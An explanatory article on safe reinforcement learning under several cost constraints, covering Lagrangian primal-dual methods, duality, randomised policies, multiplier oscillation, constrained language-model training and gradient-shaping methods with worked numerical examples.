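# Safe reinforcement learning with several constraints and several learners

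## What does it mean to learn under a cost constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measured harm, such as collisions, motor strain or excess speed, below a set level. Most of the theory concerns one agent with one kind of harm to limit. This case comes first because it supplies nearly all the tools that researchers later extend to several limits and several agents.

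The agent meets its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state (a robot's joint angles and speed, say), picks an action, and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is a Markov decision process. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards along a run, counts later ones for less, and averages over the randomness:

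J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

This is the expected discounted return. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second number at each step, the cost c, and a limit d. Write C(π) for the expected discounted total of the cost, computed exactly as J(π) is for the reward. The problem is then:

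maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A policy is feasible if it keeps the cost within the limit. Each additional cost has its own limit. With several agents in one environment, the CMDP becomes a constrained Markov game.

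Cost below the limit does not count against a policy. An agent with a limit of 25 gains nothing by cutting its cost from 20 to 10, and if it can earn more reward by letting its cost rise to 25, the best policy lets it rise.

### Why not just penalise the cost?

A common shortcut is to pick a weight w and train on the reward r − wc. The weight sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth, and nobody knows the right value in advance. An engineer can often state how many collisions per thousand trips are tolerable, but is much less likely to know how many metres of progress one collision is worth. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that no simple relation links the weight to the cost of the trained policy, so tuning the weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

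Small changes in the penalty weight can greatly change what an agent learns. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided the cost and never learned to earn any reward.

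A penalty weight also doesn't carry over from one robot to another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) reports tests on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay under 25%. The same weight of 0.1 brought a two-legged walker down to 13.6% but left a humanoid over the limit at 28.5%. It brought the "half-cheetah" robot down to 13.9%, but with a reward of about −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 with no penalty. The paper's own method, which adjusts the weight during training, achieved a reward of 1,547.1 on the half-cheetah at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. On the walker, the adaptive method achieved only 591.6, while training with no penalty achieved 3,364.1 and already met the limit.

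Later sweeps also suggest that the right penalty weight depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest fixed weight that kept more than 75% of the unpenalised return in each of five environments, and these weights ranged from 1 to 30. This shows how large the penalty can be before the return falls too far, which is only indirect evidence of the right weight. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks. The weight needed to meet a given cost limit differed between tasks and changed with the limit. In one task, where a simple robot moves in a circle, the return dropped steeply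 when the cost was pushed below about 20, but allowing a cost above 20 raised the return very little.

### Letting the price adjust

The alternative is to raise or lower the penalty during training until the limit holds. The tool for this is the Lagrangian, which folds the limit into the objective with an adjustable price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Suppose someone sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 minimizes L, which then equals J(π). Choosing the policy that maximizes this minimized L is therefore the same as solving the original constrained problem.

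Now reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so what remains is an ordinary learning problem with reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on it. Call the maximum D(λ). It is a ceiling on what any feasible policy can earn, because a feasible policy has L at least as large as J. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this ceiling as low as possible. The slope of D is d − C(π), with π the best policy at the current λ, so a downhill step of size η gives the update:

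new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

If the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, the measured cost is 30 and the limit is 25, the new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.1 × (30 − 25) = 1.0. Each unit of cost then subtracts twice as much from the agent's reward as before. The max keeps the multiplier from going negative when the cost is far below the limit, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for doing harm.

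Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy for the current multiplier, which is the weight on cost in the objective, and updating the multiplier. Tessler and colleagues update the policy faster than the multiplier, so that the policy has nearly settled before the multiplier changes. They prove convergence to a feasible policy, but the proof assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible, which is hard to check for a neural network.

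In practice the multiplier tends to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the cost limit as a setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat, and the multiplier as the control signal. In these terms, the standard update is integral control. It accumulates past violations, so the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is over the limit, and is too high by the time the cost comes down. To correct this, the paper adds terms that react to the current violation and to its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and includes both earlier updates as special cases.

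No update rule is clearly best. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard rule with a version of the 2020 controller, though only at one setting and with the rate-of-change term switched off. On a navigation task with a limit of 10, the standard rule ended at an average cost of 9.06 and the controller at 27.47. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, the controller's cost was lower, at 24.85 against 26.73 for the standard rule. Updating the multiplier automatically still leaves its starting value and step size to be chosen by hand, though these are easier to guess than a fixed multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a software library's documentation page, warns that large values can reduce reward and small ones can allow violations.

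### When does the price mechanism find the right answer?

D(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, but it may be well above what any of them can reach. The duality gap is the distance between the lowest such bound and the best feasible reward. There is no reason to expect a gap of zero for a general problem with a non-concave objective, and J(π) is non-concave in the policy's action probabilities. Mixing the action probabilities of two policies state by state does not, in general, give a policy with the average of their returns.

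A change of variable rescues the situation. Instead of describing a policy by what it does in each state, describe it by how often it ends up doing each thing. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency of each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one. Reward and cost then become plain weighted sums:

J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

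C(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Both are linear in x. The remaining conditions are linear too. No frequency may be negative, and the total frequency of a state must equal (1 − γ) times the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow arriving from all state-action pairs. When someone knows the transition probabilities and the states are few enough to list in a table, the CMDP is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. Dividing x(s, a) by the total frequency of state s turns the solution back into a policy.

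In a toy example, a robot has one state and two actions. Going fast earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, and going slow earns 1 at no cost. With γ = 0.9, discounted totals are ten times the per-step average, so always going fast earns 20 at a cost of 10, and always going slow earns 10 at no cost. If the cost limit is 4, the linear programme puts a frequency of 0.4 on fast, and the robot earns 14 by choosing fast at random 40% of the time. With several limits, the best policy may need to randomise more. If cost is weighted by a multiplier λ, fast is the better action when λ is below 1, and the ceiling on reward is 20 − 6λ. When λ is above 1, slow is better and the ceiling is 10 + 4λ. The ceiling is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 14, the reward of the best feasible policy.

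Paternain and colleagues proved that this agreement is general. Their theorem shows that the duality gap of a single-agent CMDP is zero under two stated assumptions, that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, C(π) < d (Slater's condition). The theorem also allows the policy to be any rule that maps states to probability distributions over actions.

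The proof starts from the best achievable reward as a function of the cost limit. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy has the average reward and the average cost. The best reward at the halfway limit is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, which makes the function concave. By a standard theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero duality gap.

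Slater's condition is usually a mild assumption, but it fails when cost counts collisions and the limit is zero, which may be the limit people most want to set. The number of collisions can't be negative, so no policy can have a cost strictly below that limit, and the theorem does not apply.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy either. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities in every state, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. They acknowledge that most networks in common use can't come this close, since many output only the mean of a distribution and perhaps its variance. The theory also assumes that training comes close to the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, which is not guaranteed in practice.

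A zero gap means that the two values agree, but it does not determine which policy the learner ends up with. In the toy case, both actions have a penalised reward of exactly 1 at the correct multiplier, λ = 1, so every policy is optimal there, including the one that always goes fast and breaks the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weights single out a policy that does so. The paper instead trains a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and keeps updating them while the agent runs after training. The agent then switches back and forth between behaviours as the multipliers change. Given Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased estimates, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability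 one, and the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

### Small steps inside the limit

At each update, constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, uses data from the current policy to estimate how reward and cost would change under nearby policies, meaning those whose action probabilities diverge from the current ones by at most a small number δ on average. It then picks the nearby policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within the limit. If no nearby policy looks feasible, it takes a step that only lowers the cost. It recalculates its multipliers at every update instead of carrying them over. Because the estimates can be wrong, the guarantee allows the new policy's cost to exceed the limit d by up to √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states,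 from following the new policy for one action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this excess is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound is very loose. Measured costs were much better than the bound, and in the simpler tasks the cost was almost exactly at the limit.

### What the limit does and does not protect

A limit on expected cost is a limit on the average cost across runs. If 99 runs out of 100 have zero cost and the last has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25. That may be acceptable if the cost measures motor wear, but not if it measures collisions with pedestrians.

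*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists some variants of the cumulative constraint. One limits the average cost per step, and another requires the total to stay under the limit with at least a given probability, which addresses rare disasters more directly. A state-wise constraint is stricter still because it must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples a robot arm whose torque must never exceed what its motors can take, a car that must always keep a minimum distance, and a drone that must stay within a range of altitudes. A single violation can wreck the hardware. It is hard to meet such a constraint through learning alone, so designers often add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

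The other distinction is when the limit has to hold. A primal-dual method should produce a feasible policy at convergence, but the policies along the way may freely break the limit. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but it does for a robot learning on a factory floor. Achiam and colleagues saw this with the ant. Under a primal-dual method, it roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could badly hurt its reward. The main attraction of constrained policy optimisation is that it aims for near-feasibility at every update.

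When a trained method is said to meet the limit, this usually means that its average cost over several training runs is within the limit. Spoor and colleagues used the standard update to train a two-legged walker ten times with a limit of 400. The final cost averaged 382 with a standard deviation of 59, so some of the walkers may well have been over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

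## What changes when one learner has several constraints?

A delivery robot may have to limit the wear on its motors and also the noise it makes. In general there are m costs, each with its own limit, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

The Lagrangian gets one multiplier per cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₘ(Cₘ(π) − dₘ)

Each multiplier follows the update rule from the one-cost case, using its own cost and its own limit.

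The duality gap is still zero. Paternain and colleagues state their theorem for any number of constraints, and extra constraints barely change the proof, because averaging the occupancy measures of two policies averages all m costs at once. Slater's condition is harder to meet, because a single policy must now stay strictly below every limit. It isn't enough for one policy to stay below the noise limit and another to stay below the limit on motor wear. The dual function D(λ) is still convex, and minimizing it means searching only m dimensions, however many parameters the policy network has. But all the multipliers affect the same policy, so changing the multiplier for wear can also change how much noise the robot makes.

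### Why not add the costs together?

Suppose wear and noise each have a limit of 10, and an engineer replaces these limits with a single limit of 20 on the sum of wear and noise. A policy with a wear of 4 and a noise of 16 passes, although it exceeds the original noise limit by 6. Lowering the combined limit to 10 would rule out that policy, but it would also rule out a policy with a wear of 9 and a noise of 9, which meets both original limits.

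A single limit on the sum of wear and noise can't replace separate limits of 10 on each. The pooled limit must be at least 20 to accept a policy with a wear of 10 and a noise of 10, but then it also accepts a policy with no wear and a noise of 20. Weighting the two costs differently doesn't help. On a graph of wear against noise, the policies that meet both separate limits fill a rectangle, while the boundary set by a limit on any weighted sum is a sloping line.

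### A worked example with two limits

Take a robot with one state and three actions. All figures are averages per step, and both limits are 0.5.

| Action | Reward | Wear | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot plays a with probability p and b with probability q, its wear is 2p and its noise is 2q, so neither probability can exceed 0.25. The reward, 10p + 8q, is highest when both equal 0.25. The best policy therefore plays a and b a quarter of the time each, does nothing the other half of the time, and earns 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

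With a price of λ₁ on wear and λ₂ on noise, the ceiling on reward is:

D(λ) = max(10 − 2λ₁, 8 − 2λ₂, 0) + 0.5λ₁ + 0.5λ₂

The dual function is lowest at λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 4, where it equals 4.5, so there is no duality gap. Each multiplier also measures how much reward the robot gains per unit when its limit is loosened. Raising the wear limit from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the robot choose action *a* 30% of the time, and its reward rises by 0.5, which is 5 times the extra 0.1. With a pooled limit of 1 on wear plus noise, the robot would choose *a* half the time and earn a reward of 5, but with twice the permitted wear.

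With the correct multipliers, a is worth 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, b is worth 8 − 4 × 2 = 0, and c is worth 0. All three tie, as fast and slow did in the one-cost example, so always playing a looks optimal even though it causes four times the permitted wear. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but an opponent can exploit any strategy other than equal thirds. For the robot, only the mix of a quarter a, a quarter b and half c puts both costs exactly at their limits, so that neither multiplier changes.

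### How much randomness do m limits require?

A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. The only feasible deterministic policy here always plays c and earns no reward, so the robot can earn a reward only by randomizing.

*Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) defines the number of randomisations as the number of actions a policy uses beyond one per state, summed over all states. If a problem with m constraints has a feasible policy, some optimal policy needs at most m randomisations. A robot with a million states and two constraints therefore needs to randomise in at most two states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proved the bound for long-run average rewards in a class of problems with finitely many states. *Constrained discounted dynamic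 programming* (1996) proved it for discounted rewards, even when the list of states is infinite. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) has a section on the number of randomisations.

This follows from counting the conditions in the linear programme for occupancy measures. The programme has one flow equation per state and one condition for each of the m limits. If it has a best solution, it has one with no more non-zero entries than conditions, so at most the number of states plus m. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most m entries for extra actions. A limit with room to spare uses one of these entries for its slack, so only binding limits can make randomness necessary. The robot has one state and two binding limits, so its solution can have three non-zero entries, and it needs all three.

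The right amount of randomness depends on where runs start. An unconstrained problem has one policy that is best from every starting state, but *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and the blog post both use a two-state example to show that this can fail under constraints. In the blog post's version, moving from the left state to the right adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a safety score that must average at least zero. Staying on the left changes neither, and starting on the right adds 1 to both. If 75% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those runs, and the safety score averages exactly zero. If every run later starts on the left, the same policy's safety score averages −1/3, which violates the constraint.

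The 2012 paper also shows that an optimal policy can be a mixture of m + 1 deterministic ones. The delivery robot could draw a, b or c at the start of each run and stick to it. Its average costs would be the same, but a quarter of its runs would have four times the permitted wear. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that limits on expected cost permit such mixtures, in which a few runs are catastrophic and many are too cautious. They propose limiting the expected amount by which a run exceeds its budget, so that runs under budget can't offset runs over it. In a simulated driving task, their agent trained with an ordinary limit had an average cost just under budget, but some runs had more than twice the budgeted cost. The new kind of limit led to fewer such overruns, with a relatively small loss of reward.

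Designers may still insist on a deterministic policy because, as the blog post notes, randomness can be hard to justify to the people it affects. The post proves that even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet all the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof turns a map of one-way streets into a decision process. Junctions are states, streets are actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen home junction. A deterministic policy that visits all N junctions once and then returns home earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). An upper and a lower limit force the total to equal that value, so a feasible policy exists only if the map has such a tour, and finding one is a classic hard problem. For randomised policies, the check is an ordinary linear problem if all costs share a discount factor. The post cites a 2000 result by Eugene Feinberg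 that the check can become NP-hard again when discount factors differ, as they might if motor wear matters over years but noise matters only for one night.

### Why the multipliers keep moving

When both penalty weights are zero, the robot chooses action a. Once the weight on wear exceeds 1, action b becomes the better choice, and noise jumps from 0 to 2 even though the weight on noise hasn't changed.

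*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a formula for this interaction when the policy shifts smoothly with the prices. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on scores learned from people's preferences. A penalty of strength τ keeps the policy near its starting point. Written for costs, the formula is:

change in Cᵢ per unit increase in λⱼ = −Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) / τ

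When two costs tend to be high together, their covariance is positive, and a small increase in the penalty weight on one lowers both. In the robot example, the covariance can be negative. If the policy chooses a and b a quarter of the time each and c half the time, wear has a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of −0.25 with noise. A small increase in the penalty weight on wear then adds one unit of noise for every three units of wear it removes. The interaction is strongest when the gradients of the two costs are nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

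The robot now takes the best action under the current multipliers and updates them with a step size of 0.2. The multipliers start at their correct values, and the robot breaks the first tie in favor of action a.

| Round | Price of wear | Price of noise | Value of a, b, c | Action played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0, 0, 0 | a |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.9 | −0.6, 0.2, 0 | b |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | −0.4, −0.4, 0 | c |
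| 4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | −0.2, −0.2, 0 | c |

In round 5 the multipliers are back at 5 and 4, and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle the robot plays a and b a quarter of the time each, which is the correct mix on average. But whenever training stops, the latest policy either breaks a limit or earns no reward. A smaller step size makes the multipliers swing less but doesn't change the order of the actions. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deliberately uses this kind of switching by continuing to update the multipliers after training.

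Gradual policy updates don't solve the problem. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain why in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, using a simple example in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With step size α, each round of updates multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), which is always more than 1, so the pair spirals outwards. To anticipate the next move and damp the rotation, they replace the current gradient g with 2g minus the previous gradient. They prove that the final policy then converges, not just the average policy, if Slater's condition holds, rewards are bounded and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy ends up near the best one.

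The step size suggested for the proof shrinks with the square root of the number of constraints, so steps with nine constraints should be a third as large as with one. The paper's language-model experiment had only one constraint and deliberately used step sizes large enough to destabilise the standard method, so it is weak evidence about training with several constraints at ordinary settings.

### Estimating m costs at once

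A learner has to estimate its true costs from samples. Many algorithms use a critic, a network that predicts the future total of a reward or cost from the current state. The usual design has one critic for the reward and one for each of the m costs. A single critic for the combined signal would take less computation, but its target would change whenever a multiplier changed.

The chances of error also add up across limits. If a policy meets each of ten limits with probability 0.95, independently, it meets all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the failures never coincide, the figure falls to 0.50. To be 95% confident about all ten without assuming independence, one can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them and require 99.5% confidence in each. This is called a union bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it requires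 only about 1.6 times as much data as 95% confidence in a single limit.

That calculation applies to a fixed policy. A learner chooses its policy using the same data, so its estimates must hold for every policy it might choose. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) uses a bound that covers all policies at once, and its data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the requirement grows in proportion to the number of constraints. This is because the proof covers a grid of possible multiplier values whose size is exponential in the number of multipliers, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that size. However, the 2020 bound has an extra factor equal to the number of states, so it can be much larger when there are many states and few constraints.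 Both are upper bounds, so neither proves that extra constraints must increase the data requirement this much.

### Several limits in language-model training

Using several constraints suits language models because developers want answers that are helpful, harmless, accurate and short. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023), an early example, set a threshold for each component of a combined reward and adjusted the weights with multipliers.

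*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that needs no critics. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues show that the multipliers are distorted by the obvious way of handling several constraints, which is to combine the reward and constraint signals using the current multipliers and then normalise the result. This effectively multiplies the weight on each normalised constraint signal by that signal's own standard deviation. If half the answers break one rule and 1% break another, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so equal multipliers give the common violation about five times the weight of the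 rare one. The combined signal's standard deviation also depends on every multiplier, so raising one multiplier changes the weight on everything else.

One fix is to normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, so the zero-gap theorem does not directly cover it.

They tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward favoured short answers, and three constraints required the answers to be correct, in the right format and valid integers. One comparison method was PPO-Lagrangian, a standard primal-dual algorithm with a learned critic. The other was GDPO, an earlier method for training on several rewards at once. The results for the two larger models were:

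| Model and method | Length (tokens) | Correct | Right format | Valid integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO-Lagrangian | 753 | 64.2% | 75.9% | 86.7% |
| 3B, GDPO | 330 | 77.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 3B, combine first | 335 | 75.1% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| 3B, normalise first | 350 | 80.2% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| 7B, PPO-Lagrangian | 328 | 89.1% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 7B, GDPO | 127 | 76.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
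| 7B, combine first | 120 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 7B, normalise first | 257 | 88.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |

At 7 billion parameters, combining first produced very short answers that met the two easy requirements, but correctness was about 16 percentage points lower than with normalising first. PPO-Lagrangian was as accurate as the new method at that size but gave longer answers. The experiment tests how multipliers behave under several limits, but none of those limits concerns harm.

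In the same paper, Girgis and colleagues ran a driving experiment that comes closer to safety. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path and required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of scenes. About 2,500 steps into training, the model had become better at staying on the drivable area but was colliding more often, and the multiplier on collisions rose sharply. On real test scenes, the trained model met the three requirements 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9% of the time, missing all three targets. PPO-Lagrangian reached 98.6%, 89.1% and 99.4%, meeting only the target for driving direction.

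## What happens when constraints pull the policy in different directions?

In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the model got better at staying on the drivable area while it collided more often. The gradients of the costs help to predict when progress on one limit will hurt another. The gradient of a cost lists how fast the cost rises as each parameter of the policy increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers that cost. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths:

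sim(gᵢ, gⱼ) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ × ‖gⱼ‖)

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this similarity to classify pairs of constraints. Two constraints are redundant if their similarity is at least κ, conflicting if it is −σ or lower, and independent if it is between −η and η. The designer picks these thresholds. With κ = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, a pair with a similarity of 0.6 fits none of the three categories.

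The paper's example is a driving scene in which a car has separate costs for leaving its lane, colliding and driving too slowly. Lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant in this scene because nearly the same change to the policy lowers both costs. Lane keeping conflicts with the minimum speed, presumably because it is easier to stay in the lane at low speed.

### Conflict depends on the current policy

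Suppose a car's speed follows a bell curve around 40 km/h. One cost counts time spent above 50 km/h, another counts time below 30, and each has a limit of 5%. The policy has two parameters, the average speed and the standard deviation. Raising the average lowers one cost and raises the other, but reducing the standard deviation lowers both. The similarity depends on which of these effects is larger:

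| Standard deviation (km/h) | Time above 50 | Time below 30 | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 31% | −0.6 |
| 10 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8 |

As the driver becomes steadier, the two constraints go from conflicting to independent to redundant, although the limits and the average speed stay the same. The steadiest driver meets both limits easily, so the limits were compatible even though the constraints conflicted at a standard deviation of 20.

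Two constraints can be impossible to satisfy together even when their gradients point in the same direction. For example, a robot might have to stay within 2 metres of each of two chargers that are 10 metres apart. No position meets both limits, but if the robot starts far to the right of both chargers, moving left reduces both distances, so the gradients have a cosine similarity of 1.

Yao and colleagues are concerned that, during training, redundant constraints can make the agent too cautious and conflicting ones can trap it near its starting behaviour. They acknowledge that neither redundancy nor conflict is a problem in itself, and that simply averaging the constraint gradients should lead to the best policy.

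### Four ways to combine the gradients

All four methods in the comparison keep a multiplier for each cost. Each method multiplies the gradient of cost i by that cost's multiplier to get gᵢ, then moves the policy along the reward gradient minus a weighted sum of the gᵢ. The methods differ only in the weights.

Equal weighting, which gives every gᵢ a weight of 1, is the ordinary Lagrangian method for several constraints. If two redundant constraints are both over their limits, both multipliers rise, so the total penalty on the behaviour they both restrict rises about twice as fast as with one constraint. The agent may then overreact before the multipliers come back down.

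Random selection uses only one of the N constraints, drawn at random, at each update. Averaged over many draws, the constraints' contribution to the update is the sum of their individual contributions divided by N. It has the same direction as under equal weighting but is smaller, and individual updates are noisier.

A third method uses only the constraint with the largest violation, Cᵢ − dᵢ, so redundant constraints can't count twice. However, it compares violations in raw units. A cost of 103 with a limit of 100 therefore takes priority over a cost of 6 with a limit of 4, although the second is 50% over its limit.

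Gradient shaping (GradS) is the method that Yao and colleagues propose. At each update, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the constraints and put the first one in a candidate set.
2. Go through the others in order. Add a constraint only if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with any constraint already in the set.
3. Draw one constraint from the set at random, each with equal probability.
4. Multiply its gᵢ by the size of the set divided by N, and use the result as the whole constraint part of the update.

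Because of the scaling in the last step, each constraint's average weight over many shuffles is its chance of entering the set, divided by N. If no pair crosses a threshold, every constraint enters and GradS is identical to random choice. If two of three constraints are redundant with each other and the third is independent of both, each of the redundant pair enters half the time, so together they count as one constraint. This changes the average direction.

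### When every pair is redundant or conflicting

Take three constraints whose gradients, with all multipliers equal to 1, are:

g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (0.98, 0.2), g₃ = (−0.9, 0.44)

The similarity of g₁ and g₂ is 0.98. The similarity of g₃ is −0.90 with g₁ and −0.79 with g₂. With a redundancy threshold of 0.8 and a conflict threshold of 0.5, whichever constraint comes first in the shuffle excludes the other two. The candidate set always has one member, so GradS multiplies that member's gradient by one third. Each constraint comes first a third of the time, and the average is therefore:

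(1/3) × (1/3) × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) = (1/9) × (1.08, 0.64) = (0.12, 0.07)

This is one ninth of the plain sum and points in the same direction, so on average GradS weakens the constraints' push relative to the reward's but doesn't resolve the conflict.

The next table shows approximately how much the average constraint step changes each cost, leaving out the reward. It includes a variant of GradS that excludes redundant constraints but keeps conflicting ones.

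| Method | Change in cost 1 | Change in cost 2 | Change in cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | −1.08 | −1.19 | +0.69 |
| Random choice | −0.36 | −0.40 | +0.23 |
| GradS | −0.12 | −0.13 | +0.08 |
| GradS, redundancy rule only | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Equal weighting raises cost 3 because the redundant pair outweighs constraint 3. Excluding only redundant constraints lowers all three costs. Adding the rule against conflicting constraints undoes this improvement, because constraint 3 is then excluded whenever constraint 1 or 2 comes first. In this example, the useful part of GradS is the removal of redundant constraints.

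The shrinkage may still help in training. If the costs stay over their limits, the multipliers can eventually grow nine times as large and cancel the factor of one ninth. Until then, GradS in this example behaves on average like equal weighting with the multipliers' starting values and step size both divided by nine. Since large values of these settings can reduce reward, some of the benefit of GradS could come from slower changes in the multipliers, which an engineer can get by adjusting one or two settings. Comparing GradS with equal weighting at smaller multiplier settings would test this, but neither of the paper's results tables includes such a run.

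### The original CRPO

Yao and colleagues call their random-choice baseline "CRPO", but they note in a footnote that they modified the original algorithm into a Lagrangian version. The original, constraint-rectified policy optimisation, comes from Xu, Liang and Lan's *CRPO* (2020) and uses no multipliers. It first estimates every cost under the current policy. If all costs are within their limits plus a small tolerance, it takes one step to raise the reward. Otherwise it picks any violated constraint and takes one step to lower that cost, ignoring the reward. The modified version can use an update to lower a cost that is already within its limit, and it keeps optimising for reward while constraints are violated, so its results are weak evidence about the original.

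The original CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing a cost as soon as a limit is broken or restored, whereas a multiplier can stay high for many updates after its cost has fallen. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO's reward shortfall and constraint violation both shrink as 1/√T after T updates, so halving either bound takes four times as many updates. For the primal-dual method they compare it with, the violation bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) when the policy uses function approximation, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. The CRPO guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from those at which it took a reward step, which may not be the final policy.

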